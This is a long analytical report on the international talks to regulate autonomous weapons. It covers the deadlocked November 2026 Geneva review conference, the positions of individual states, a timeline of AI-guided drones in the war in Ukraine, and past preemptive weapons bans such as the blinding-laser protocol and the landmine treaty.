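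It would also be hard to define which systems a treaty covers. Israel has compared its system to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"*. Armies everywhere use software to sort intelligence, and a rule broad enough to cover Lavender might also cover Project Maven, or even a spreadsheet with a risk column. Some of these tools may protect civilians. Sylvia notes that if a system is accurate, a high threshold for identifying a target reduces the risk of killing the wrong person. Such a rule would also be harder to enforce than one on drones, because no one can tell from a bomb crater how long an officer looked at the target's file.

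These objections are stronger against calling the software a weapon than against regulating how people use it. States could agree that an officer must examine the evidence behind every proposed target, regardless of how it was proposed or which weapon will hit it. They could also require armies to record the score, the threshold and the time spent on the review. These rules would work equally well for a database and a neural network, so states would not have to settle what counts as AI.

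The idea is making little progress in Geneva. L'Antidiplomatico's *AI, armi e sorveglianza*, summarising a report in Middle East Eye, notes that delegates at the November 2026 Review Conference barely mentioned the Palestinians.

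## Did the technology outrun the talks, or did states block them?

States blocked the talks more than the technology outran them. By the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, most parties to the Convention wanted to negotiate a treaty, but a few military powers, led by Russia, used the consensus rule to stop them. Rapid progress in drones made each year of delay more harmful, but it explains little of the delay itself.

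### The week in Geneva

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

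Delegates discussed neither proposal on the first day. On Monday 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The objection kept the conference from adopting an agenda, and its president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, halted the session before noon. Six hours later he still had no solution and postponed further closed-door talks until Tuesday. Russia called the EU's behaviour "irresponsible", according to Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU* (2026). Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

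Russia had set out its complaint in September, at a meeting to prepare for the conference. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said observers had abused their position in 2022 and 2023 by making "accusatory, politicized statements", and that the rules of procedure give them no automatic right to speak in plenary. Russia let the meeting go ahead on condition that observers kept to their specialities and accused no state. Otherwise, the delegate said, the decision to confirm the rules would be "null and void". He added that the arrangement set no precedent for later meetings, so Russia was free to raise the matter again in November.

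The tactic was not new. Russia agreed to confirm the rules for the November 2024 annual meeting only if observers faced certain restrictions (Varella 2024, *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*). Delegates held that meeting informally instead. A conference has to settle its rules and agenda by consensus before it can take formal decisions, so a government can use up days by blocking either one, without having to defend its position on the weapons themselves.

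The objection forced the delegates into informal talks. On Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Several states that have not joined the Convention were also shut out of the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at Thöni in protest. The conference should have ended on Friday evening, but the negotiators continued until shortly before 5 am on Saturday.

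The procedural disputes also prevented the conference from carrying out its regular review of how states apply the Convention and its protocols. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said she was disappointed by this at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### What did the conference decide?

The conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes the agreement's instruction to "elaborate" an instrument, which the group must do by consensus. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the instrument will cover how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group will recommend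 the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

Thöni said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The replacement verb had been used in Geneva before. Under the 2021 mandate, the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and under the 2023 mandate they were to "formulate" a set of elements (United Nations, 2025). The verbs have barely changed in five years, but what the experts are asked to produce has grown from possible measures to elements of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself.

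Delegates can bargain over a text just as hard when they "elaborate" it as when they "negotiate" it, and they have done so since 2024. Treaty supporters failed to get a decision on legal form. Delegates will return to that question in 2028, when a single objection can again stop a binding protocol. Treaty supporters did better on timing, since two years is much closer to the one year they wanted than to the five the United States wanted.

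Thöni and Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement". Thöni stressed that the parties had agreed to start work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. Nakamitsu acknowledged that the outcome missed Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, but said the way to one was "still open". She urged governments to begin work as early as Monday.

The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and warned that the risks had intensified throughout 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" and complained that observers could not follow many of the discussions. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objected that the agreement set out no steps for adopting new rules. For the most part, the officials were comparing the mandate with the previous one, while the campaigners were comparing it with the treaty Guterres had asked for.

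The ICRC also told governments to act on the October resolution of the General Assembly's First Committee. Of the 177 states that took part in the committee's vote, 163 (92%) supported negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained. Press accounts up to 24 November report no plenary vote on the resolution.

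### Who wanted what, and why?

Both camps say that people must keep control of these weapons, but they disagree about who decides what control means. According to another United Nations transcript, Russia said in the September debate that human control was important for compliance with the law but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. One army could then count choosing a search area as control, while another might require an operator who can call off the attack. Austria wanted a treaty partly to avoid such a "myriad of national approaches". New Zealand asked for common obligations and standards, and Norway said states had yet to work out the limits of acceptable autonomy.

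In a related complaint, the ICRC said the text the experts had just adopted restated general rules of humanitarian law without turning them into guidance that developers and soldiers could use. Its delegate was keen to prevent another round of the same talks and stressed that the group's old mandate was finished.

Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, on the grounds that humanitarian law already applies in full. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and can reduce harm, but gave no evidence. Better target recognition could in principle spare some civilians, but a Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia appears to have killed three people because it could not clear an apartment building.

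The United States was more accommodating. It wanted the experts to keep clarifying how existing law applies, and states to voluntarily share information about their own practice. It also asked for more sessions each year and for subgroups on legal and technical questions, which suggests it was not only trying to stall. At the November conference, the Americans said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. Israel said little in September beyond stressing that the experts' report did not prejudge the legal form of any rules.

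India argued most clearly for protecting innovation. It said a future framework should not impede legitimate research and development or stigmatise new technologies, and it wanted the experts to have enough time to deliberate. Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

Some treaty supporters were willing to accept a hybrid agreement. Switzerland was open to combining legally binding and politically binding parts, Norway wanted guidelines alongside prohibitions, and HeadTopics reports that France tried to build support for a hybrid during the conference. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* takes a similar position and criticises a "ban or bust" mentality. A hybrid would still have required opponents of a treaty to accept some binding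 rules.

### Where press accounts and official statements conflict

According to Antena 3, the Guardian named South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a new binding law. The Guardian also reported that European and NATO states supported or would accept a new protocol, which would include four of those six. The table compares the Guardian's account with what each government said in September, though some may have changed their positions by November.

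| State | Press account of the November conference | Its own position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Supported or would accept a protocol | Favoured new rules for emerging technologies and a "mutually acceptable" mandate; did not call for a binding treaty |
| Ukraine | Supported or would accept a protocol | Did not speak in the debate on autonomous weapons |
| Britain | Opposed binding law | Wanted a new mandate with broad support; did not mention legal form |
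| France | Opposed binding law | Said the mandate could be one for negotiations, but would accept another that won consensus |
| Germany | Opposed binding law | Wanted further work on a "meaningful instrument"; did not mention legal form |
| Japan | Opposed binding law | Wanted more discussion, leading to rules that could command consensus |
| South Korea | Opposed binding law | Wanted discussions to continue with all major states involved |
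| Türkiye | Opposed binding law | Told the expert group it did not want the elements to become the basis of a binding treaty |

Only Türkiye clearly fits the description. France fits it least, since it was among the states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in 2025, as was Germany. Britain, Japan and South Korea tied the next step to consensus or to the participation of the major powers. This lets Russia and the United States decide when treaty negotiations can begin, though it does not reject a treaty.

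China's statement is compatible with almost any outcome. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", and its abstention in October is consistent with that. The evidence on Ukraine's position is thin. The Ukrainian site LB.ua also lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, but LB.ua relies on the Guardian too.

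### The talks and the weapons side by side

The table lists the main decisions in Geneva alongside the main reports of weapons in use. It separates weapons with terminal guidance from those that select their own targets.

| Date | Talks | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | The parties put the subject on their agenda and experts meet informally | The Phalanx and Harpy, which select targets without AI, are already in service |
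| 2017 | The formal expert group begins; Russia calls discussion pointless without working prototypes | – |
| November 2018 | A few states stop a mandate aimed at a treaty | – |
| March 2020 | The experts have only non-binding principles, from 2019 | Libya's government side uses the Kargu-2; nobody has proved autonomous attacks |
| December 2021 | The Sixth Review Conference does not open negotiations | – |
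| October–November 2023 | The UN and ICRC ask for a treaty by 2026; the parties ask the experts for "elements" | A Ukrainian manufacturer claims small-scale attacks without human oversight |
| August 2024 | The experts begin work on the first rolling text | Ukraine announces its first purchase of drones with terminal guidance |
| November 2024 | Russia's objections force the annual meeting into informal mode | – |
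| February 2025 | – | Russia's V2U enters combat, at least partly with terminal guidance |
| November 2025 | The annual meeting lasts 31 minutes; 44 states say they are ready to negotiate | – |
| July 2026 | The experts debate a new draft | A Russian drone that probably chose its own aim point kills three people in Zaporizhzhia |
| September 2026 | The experts adopt the elements text | Ukraine claims tenfold growth since January in hits with AI guidance |
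| November 2026 | The Seventh Review Conference extends the talks to 2028 | – |

States decided to discuss these weapons more than ten years before Ukraine first bought guided drones. Diplomats therefore had a long head start on the AI-guided weapons, though not on the Harpy.

### Did the weapons change too quickly for the diplomats?

Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that diplomats are "very slow". Ukrainian manufacturers can adapt a guidance module to a new drone in a few weeks, while the expert group met for ten days a year. The United States said rapid advances were part of the reason a shared characterisation of autonomous weapons had taken so long. Norway, which wanted a treaty, also said some measures had not matured in time for the September text.

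But the technology that spread fastest was terminal guidance, which the experts' characterisation leaves out. Even if states had signed a treaty based on that text before 2024, it would not have stopped Ukraine from buying guidance modules that year. AI-guided weapons that do fall under the characterisation are still much rarer. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts, but not in large numbers. Swissinfo reported that at a press conference in August 2026 the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used such weapons. The ICRC was firmer in its advocacy paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, which calls them "already a reality". That is true at least of older weapons such as the Harpy.

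Those older weapons also show that states could have taken up the basic legal question without waiting for new technology. A rule on how large an area a weapon may search, or on whether it may target people, applies equally to a radar-seeking drone from the last century and to a quadcopter with a neural network. The experts' chair, In den Bosch, told the September meeting that the characterisation was meant to withstand the test of time, and if it does, most of it could have been written ten years earlier.

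Comparing autonomous weapons with older subjects under the same Convention gives a better test. Talks on those subjects have also stalled, even though the weapons barely change, which suggests that fast-changing technology is not the main problem. New Zealand said in September that states had prevented dedicated discussions of incendiary weapons in recent years, despite evidence of their use. It called mines other than anti-personnel mines "unfinished business from two decades ago". At the same meeting, Russia refused to consider new rules on explosive weapons in towns and cities because it thought existing law was sufficient.

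Russia also kept opposing restrictions as its reasons changed. In 2017 it said there was no point in discussing autonomous weapons without working prototypes, according to Reflex's *Rusko zákaz OSN nezajímá*. It admitted that states had banned undeveloped weapons before, but said autonomous weapons were too broad and poorly understood a class, and feared that a ban would hold back civilian AI. By 2026 prototypes existed, and Russia cited the weapons' advantages as a reason not to restrict them. This closely follows the Collingridge dilemma, in which states know too little about a technology to regulate it early and have too much invested in it later. It also suggests that Russia would have opposed restrictions even if the technology had developed more slowly.

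The war in Ukraine has made it harder to agree on limits for autonomous weapons. Jamming gave both armies a strong reason to want drones that can fight without a radio link, and they would give up more by accepting limits now than they would have in 2018. The speed of the technology mattered to that extent, but it had this effect because earlier meetings had ended without a decision.

### How much did a few states block?

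Campaigners have made nearly the same complaint three times, that a minority of states blocked what the majority wanted. In November 2018 the annual meeting ended at 11:55 pm on a Friday without the mandate that most states wanted, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries Including the US and Russia Hamper Discussions* (2018). After the 2021 Review Conference, Human Rights Watch accused major military powers of thwarting a majority again in *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021). Largely the same states were opposed in 2026.

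These organisations all campaign for a treaty, and the earlier majorities are hard to verify. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* says only that "many" of the 125 parties in 2021 wanted a total ban. Only 44 states had said they were ready to negotiate by November 2025, though Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than half of the parties by the following August. Ireland said in September that a majority of the parties had called for negotiations, citing one joint statement by 47 states and another by the African parties.

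A state can want some kind of treaty without endorsing a particular draft, so the low figure for 2025 does not prove that a treaty lacked majority support in 2018 or 2021. But the case that states blocked the talks is strongest for 2026 and weaker for earlier years.

The slow timetable was also partly due to the consensus rule. The parties set the timetable in the 2023 mandate, a month after the UN and the ICRC asked for a treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) called that mandate the lowest common denominator. But more days would not necessarily have helped. Panama, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, suggested in September that the experts meet for at most five days if they received no mandate to negotiate. It saw little point in paying for the same discussion again.

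The last days of the September session are a smaller test of the two explanations. The United States said the group had needed more time on some questions, including when states should review a weapon they have modified. Ireland said the chair's June draft had already covered legal reviews after modification, as well as predictability, reliability and traceability. Delegates removed all of these at the end. They also dropped a requirement for a person to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets, according to Norway, and a prohibition on unpredictable weapons, according to the ICRC. Lack of time does not easily explain why delegates deleted passages that had already been drafted.

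Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report was significantly weakened, but that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules. Consensus thus produced a weaker text in September despite growing support for a stronger one.

Russia's Foreign Ministry calls the Convention the "only optimal" place to discuss autonomous weapons and has objected to a parallel discussion in New York. In a 2025 statement to the UN, Russia said that the Geneva experts keep a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests. In Geneva, Russia alone can block a proposal that it thinks upsets this balance, while in the General Assembly it would have only one vote in 193.

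### What would majority voting have changed?

A negotiating mandate would almost certainly have passed a vote in November 2026. More than 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty during the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. Even a two-thirds majority of the 128 parties would have required only 86 votes, although some of those countries may have been observers rather than parties. The result would have been less certain in 2021, and even less certain in 2018.

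Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months. On that estimate:

- Talks that began after the November 2018 meeting would have produced a text in February 2020, just before the offensive in Libya.
- Talks that began after the December 2021 conference would have produced one in March 2023, 17 months before Ukraine announced its first purchase of guided drones.
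- Talks that began in November 2023 would have ended in February 2025, the month the V2U entered combat.

A treaty can take years to come into force after states adopt it, and the Convention took about three after its adoption in 1980. If states had begun negotiating a treaty in late 2021, the same delay would have put it in force around March 2026, four months before the Zaporizhzhia attack and a year after the V2U's first use. Only a start in 2018 would have put the rules in force well ahead of these weapons. Docherty's estimate may also be optimistic for talks that include the treaty's opponents, since states negotiated the cluster munitions ban outside the Convention, where they didn't need everyone's consent.

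More importantly, the treaty probably would not have bound the armies most likely to use the weapons. Russia, the United States and Israel voted against starting negotiations in October, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could have sent the same drone to the same petrol station, subject to the same legal duties it has now. If Ukraine had joined, it would have had to restrict drones such as the Hornet while Russia did not, so it would have had good reason to put off joining during the war. Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones would have remained legal anyway, because a pilot picks the target.

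Majority voting would therefore have produced a treaty sooner without changing much on the battlefields in Ukraine. The treaty would mainly have affected the roughly 100 states that want binding rules, many of which may buy or build such weapons later. They would at least have shared a definition of human control, which Austria and New Zealand were asking for.

The majority could also do more than it has. In September, Panama suggested that the parties explore Article 8 of the Convention, which requires only a majority. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had listed that route in a working paper on possible next steps. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as another forum. But some treaty supporters don't want to leave the consensus process. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned in the same statement against moving the talks outside the Convention,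 saying that dividing them among several forums could deepen the disagreements.

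## Have arms treaties ever come before a weapon was in use?

States have restricted a few weapons before any army used them in war, usually weapons they did not expect to need. The clearest success is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the Convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions came decades after armies adopted them, though governments then negotiated each treaty in little more than a year.

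### Which bans came early?

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or similar new craft. Such weapons barely existed, though Austria had floated unmanned balloons with bombs over Venice in 1849, to little effect. Some delegates wanted a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American delegate, argued for a five-year limit. He thought the balloons of his day were too inaccurate to be worth defending, but expected that better aircraft might one day strike decisive points and shorten battles. Russia made a similar argument in 2026, saying that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

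The main powers gave up bombing from the air only while they could not do it well. The first Zeppelin flew in 1900 and the Wright brothers' aeroplane in 1903. The 1899 Hague declaration against bombing from the air had lapsed by the time the powers met there again in 1907, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign its renewal. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya, the first bombing from an aeroplane.

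The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) mentions this in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* as the other ban that people commonly cite as preemptive. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders on the ground, and Germany's defenders argued that the ban did not apply because a cylinder is not a projectile.

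The 1967 Outer Space Treaty lasted much better. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had done. Both put forward drafts in June 1966, and the treaty opened for signature in January 1967. The United Nations committee that negotiated it works by consensus, but only those two governments could have built the weapon. Neither needed it, because missiles on the ground were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit.

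The Soviet Union developed a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit. American officials judged in 1967 that this did not breach the treaty. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit in nearly 60 years, although the treaty provides no inspectors to check what satellites carry.

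### How did states come to ban blinding lasers?

Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings on the subject between 1989 and 1991. By 1995 several prototypes existed, and the Chinese company Norinco was offering a portable model, the ZM-87, for sale. The ICRC warned that year's Review Conference that manufacturers were about to export the weapons on a large scale. It expected each one to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, according to *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic.

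The low price of blinding lasers gave rich armies a reason to support a ban. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting estimated that only developed countries would have the weapons for 20 or 30 years at most. After that, their soldiers would be at risk from anyone who could afford a rifle. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

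The United States had invested in the technology and resisted restrictions for years. Shortly before it spoke at the conference in September 1995, its defence department announced a policy against using lasers to blind. The United States then agreed to a protocol, provided that armies could keep lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment. France and Germany wanted to forbid blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain wanted to forbid only weapons designed to blind permanently. The American position prevailed in a closed meeting. Delegates adopted the protocol by consensus on 13 October 1995, and it came into force on 30 July 1998.

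Norinco reportedly made about 22 ZM-87 blinding lasers before it stopped production in 2000, so Human Rights Watch seems to have been wrong when it wrote that nobody had ever produced such weapons. Crootof is much more sceptical of the precedent than Human Rights Watch, but agrees that no state had used blinding lasers in armed conflict. American allegations that Russian, Chinese or North Korean forces have since used the ZM-87 are still disputed.

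The laser protocol passed under the same consensus rule that Russia used to hold up the November 2026 conference. That rule is less of an obstacle when the governments that could build a weapon decide they can do without it. The protocol came nine years after the first proposal, so states banned these lasers early only because the weapons also developed slowly.

### Which treaties came late but quickly?

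Armies had laid antipersonnel mines in large numbers for more than half a century before governments banned them. In May 1996 the Convention's parties tightened an existing protocol on mines but did not agree on a ban. Canada therefore invited willing governments to Ottawa that October and challenged them to return with a finished treaty. The governments adopted the text in Oslo in September 1997 and signed it in December, 14 months after the Ottawa meeting.

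The talks had two rules that the Convention lacks. Delegates could decide by a two-thirds majority if they failed to reach consensus. Only states that supported a ban could vote, though others could observe. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part, tried to add exceptions and did not sign.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. Only 25 states had backed a declaration against them at the Convention's Review Conference in November 2006. Norway invited supporters to Oslo in February 2007, and governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China backed a weaker protocol on cluster munitions under the Convention, but about 50 states that supported the treaty used the consensus rule to block it because they feared it would make the weapons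 respectable again.

Docherty estimates that states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months, close to the 14 and 15 months that the diplomacy took in these two cases. But that diplomacy followed years of campaigning, and the main opponents were absent or unable to vote.

The Arms Trade Treaty is the best example of how to get around a veto without leaving the United Nations. It requires exporters to assess whether a buyer would use conventional arms for serious violations of the law, but it bans no weapon. The General Assembly began the process in December 2006. A conference that required consensus ran out of time in July 2012, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a second one on 28 March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with China, India and Russia abstaining. No government had to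 join, but the three that had blocked the text could no longer stop others from joining.

| Treaty | State of the weapon | How governments decided | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on balloons, 1899 | Almost unused | Each state chose whether to sign | One conference | It lapsed; aeroplanes dropped bombs from 1911 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None in orbit | Consensus | 7 months from the first drafts | No known nuclear weapon in orbit |
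| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes, with one model on sale | Consensus under the Convention | 9 years from the first proposal | No confirmed use in war |
| Ottawa landmine treaty, 1997 | In wide use for decades | Two-thirds vote available | 14 months | Use fell, then rose; five withdrawals |
| Cluster munitions convention, 2008 | In use since the Second World War | Two-thirds vote available | 15 months | Members destroyed their stocks; one withdrawal |
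| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Ordinary trade in existing arms | Consensus failed; majority vote | 6 years; 5 days after the veto | More than 110 parties, without Russia or the United States |

### What did the early bans have in common?

Low military value best distinguishes the weapons whose bans lasted from those whose bans did not. Orbiting bombs and blinding lasers offered armies little that they lacked. Aerial bombing looked equally dispensable in 1899, but the main powers lost interest in a ban once aircraft improved. A ban's prospects therefore depend on how useful governments expect the weapon to be, which they can overestimate or underestimate.

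States give up less by banning a weapon when they have a substitute for it. The nuclear powers had ground-based missiles, and an army without blinding lasers could still stop a soldier from aiming by dazzling him for a few seconds or shooting him. Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" that the laser protocol allows lasers that kill but not those that blind, though she thinks the military logic explains it.

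Agreement is easier when few governments have a weapon, because fewer have to change their plans. Two governments could settle whether to allow bombs in orbit. More were interested in lasers, but few had a laser weapon close to production. Agreement on autonomous weapons is harder because the cameras and computers they need are cheap civilian products, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies alone make AI drones.

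Clear definitions have made weapons bans easier to accept but also easier to evade. The laser protocol covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could tell which lasers they had to give up and which they could keep. The ban on gas projectiles was also clear, and Germany evaded it by delivering gas by other means. The capability test that the Geneva experts chose for autonomous weapons is harder to evade, but it covers far more weapons. To write a rule that works, the experts may have to give up the narrow scope that made the laser ban acceptable.

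There are too few early bans to show which of these conditions is necessary. Governments also rarely record the weapons they decide not to build, so it is hard to tell whether a treaty kept a weapon out of use or whether it would have gone unused anyway because it was a poor idea.

### Are blinding lasers a good precedent for autonomous weapons?

Human Rights Watch presented the laser protocol as a model in 2015 because the debates over blinding lasers and autonomous weapons raised similar concerns. Critics of both weapons worried that they would spread to repressive governments and armed groups, that existing law left their status unclear, and that many people would find them abhorrent. Governments had also feared in 1995 that a ban would hold back useful lasers, but armies went on developing laser guidance and surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight.

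Crootof replied within weeks that the comparison left out what had made the laser ban succeed. She combined her own study of past bans with one by the legal scholar Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make success more likely. Three of them match conditions above: low military value, an available substitute and a clear definition. The number of holders is not on her list. A ban also has better prospects if:

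- people understand the weapon's effects and can easily compare it with older ones;
- governments have regulated it or something similar before;
- armed forces have not yet built it into their units, and it would not upset how they fight;
- it causes needless suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians;
- the public finds it notorious, governments are committed, and others can detect a violation.

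She found that only one of the twelve, the strength of the public campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant, inconclusive or weighed against one. Autonomous weapons can react faster than any person and work where no person could survive. They can carry any kind of warhead, so they need not cause a special kind of injury. An army can also use some of them without endangering civilians. In her view, they resemble the crossbow and the submarine, which states failed to ban, more than the blinding laser.

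Human Rights Watch had anticipated part of this. It conceded that autonomous weapons might transform warfare in a way that lasers would not have, and argued that this greater danger made an early ban more urgent. That may be right, but armies also have more reason to refuse a ban on a revolutionary weapon. Urgency does not answer Crootof's point, which was about what governments would accept. Eleven more years without a treaty support her forecast.

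Her argument is weaker in two places. Antipersonnel mines also failed to meet some of her conditions in 1997, since many armies owned them, valued them and planned to use them, yet most governments gave them up. Her conditions may therefore be better at predicting which states will join a treaty than whether one can exist. Armies can also now partly replace drones that select their own targets with ones that use fibre-optic control and terminal guidance, so a ban on the former would leave Ukraine most of what it uses today. Ukraine would lose more at long range, where neither a cable nor a radio link reaches, and in missile defence, where people react too slowly.

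The two sides also disagreed about whether a preemptive ban was still possible. The campaigners wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet, while Crootof wrote that armies were already using autonomous weapons. If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, as it does under the experts' characterisation, states missed the chance of a preemptive ban long before the talks began. They could still pursue the narrower aim of acting before armies field large numbers of AI-guided weapons that hunt people or vehicles.

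Even the laser ban has critics. Just Security, an American legal site, published an objection to the ICRC's claim that nobody could recover from laser blindness or replace lost sight. Treatments for blindness are improving quickly, and a law that bans a particular technology can outlast the facts that justified it. This has done the laser protocol no visible harm, because no army is pressing to have the weapon back. The problem is more serious for autonomous weapons, because a ban based on their inability to tell a soldier from a civilian would lose its justification if they became better at this than people.

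Crootof thought states might regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not ban them, as they had with nuclear weapons. She favoured a framework treaty with protocols on separate problems, such as accountability and the spread of the weapons, or, failing that, a group of experts under the Convention. The parties created the group a year later.

### Would a different campaign have worked better?

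In 2020 the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against killer robots with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They concluded that the newer campaign was copying methods that did not suit autonomous weapons. "Blinding is cruel" and "mines maim civilians" are simple messages about injuries that people can picture. Autonomy causes no characteristic injury, and engineers can add it to almost any weapon, so campaigners have no single object to photograph and condemn. The phrase "killer robots" attracted attention, but it made the subject sound like science fiction and helped governments dismiss it as premature.

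They recommended that campaigners make three changes. The first was to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, an objection that better sensors cannot remove. The second was to ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category. The third was to press the Convention's parties to vote before taking the subject elsewhere, since the parties decide by consensus out of custom and the treaty does not strictly require it. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, also argues that a binding duty of human control is hard to agree under the Convention but feasible.

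The campaign was already moving towards the second recommendation, and the elements text of September 2026 contains a passage on human judgement and control. This change of emphasis did not persuade the main opponents. Russia agrees that human control matters but wants each state to decide what it means. The focus on a positive duty has therefore shifted the disagreement from which weapons to forbid to how much control to require.

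Under the dignity argument, even a perfectly accurate machine should not decide to kill, but a general who believes that software would kill fewer civilians can reply that saving lives matters more than dignity. Campaigners probably need the argument about accuracy as well, because governments that reject the moral claim may still worry about weapons that hit the wrong people.

Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that it was too early to move the talks out of the Convention, because only 30 of its parties supported a ban and no influential state had taken the lead as Canada and Norway once had. They cited research suggesting that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states, or roughly 64, before it spreads quickly. Far more than that now favour a binding instrument. It is less certain that an influential state has taken the lead, since Austria has led much of the work but makes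 few of the weapons.

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* argued that the campaigners had waited too long to leave the Convention. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left after one failed Review Conference, but this one had stayed for two. The article gave the pandemic as one reason for the delay. The campaigners have now stayed for a third, and its mandate keeps the talks under consensus until 2028. The case for voting inside the Convention depends on Russia and the United States staying after they lose a vote. If they left, the treaty would cover much the same states as one negotiated elsewhere.

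### Do late treaties still work?

The Ottawa treaty came into force on 1 March 1999 and changed its members' behavior. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled antipersonnel mines. By late 2025, 31 members had also finished clearing their land of mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (2025). Clearance teams destroyed another 115,000 mines in 2025, according to the British charity MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

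The campaign's researchers counted more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, the lowest year. The count rose to 7,093 in 2020, fell to about 4,700 in 2022 and reached 6,929 in 2025, according to The Insider. Researchers now find a larger share of casualties than they did in 1999, so the early fall was probably steeper than these figures suggest.

The total includes all mines and explosive remnants of war, many of which the treaty does not ban. MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) reports that factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, about a quarter of that year's total and three times as many as in 2020. Improvised mines that the victim sets off caused another 2,077. Armed groups, which cannot sign treaties, make most of those mines.

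The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) attributes the 10% rise in 2025 to newly laid mines, particularly in Myanmar, and to refugees' return to Syria. But casualties in Syria rose from 1,015 to 1,602, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the global increase, while those in Myanmar fell from 2,029 to 1,891. The Syrian victims were mostly people returning home to land mined during the war. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the treaty stopped working in 2025, though Myanmar's toll, still the highest in the world, does reflect new use.

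Neither country belongs to the treaty, and together they had half of all casualties. Afghanistan had the most casualties of any member, with almost 500. This pattern could arise because the treaty restrains its members or because governments that want to lay mines do not join.

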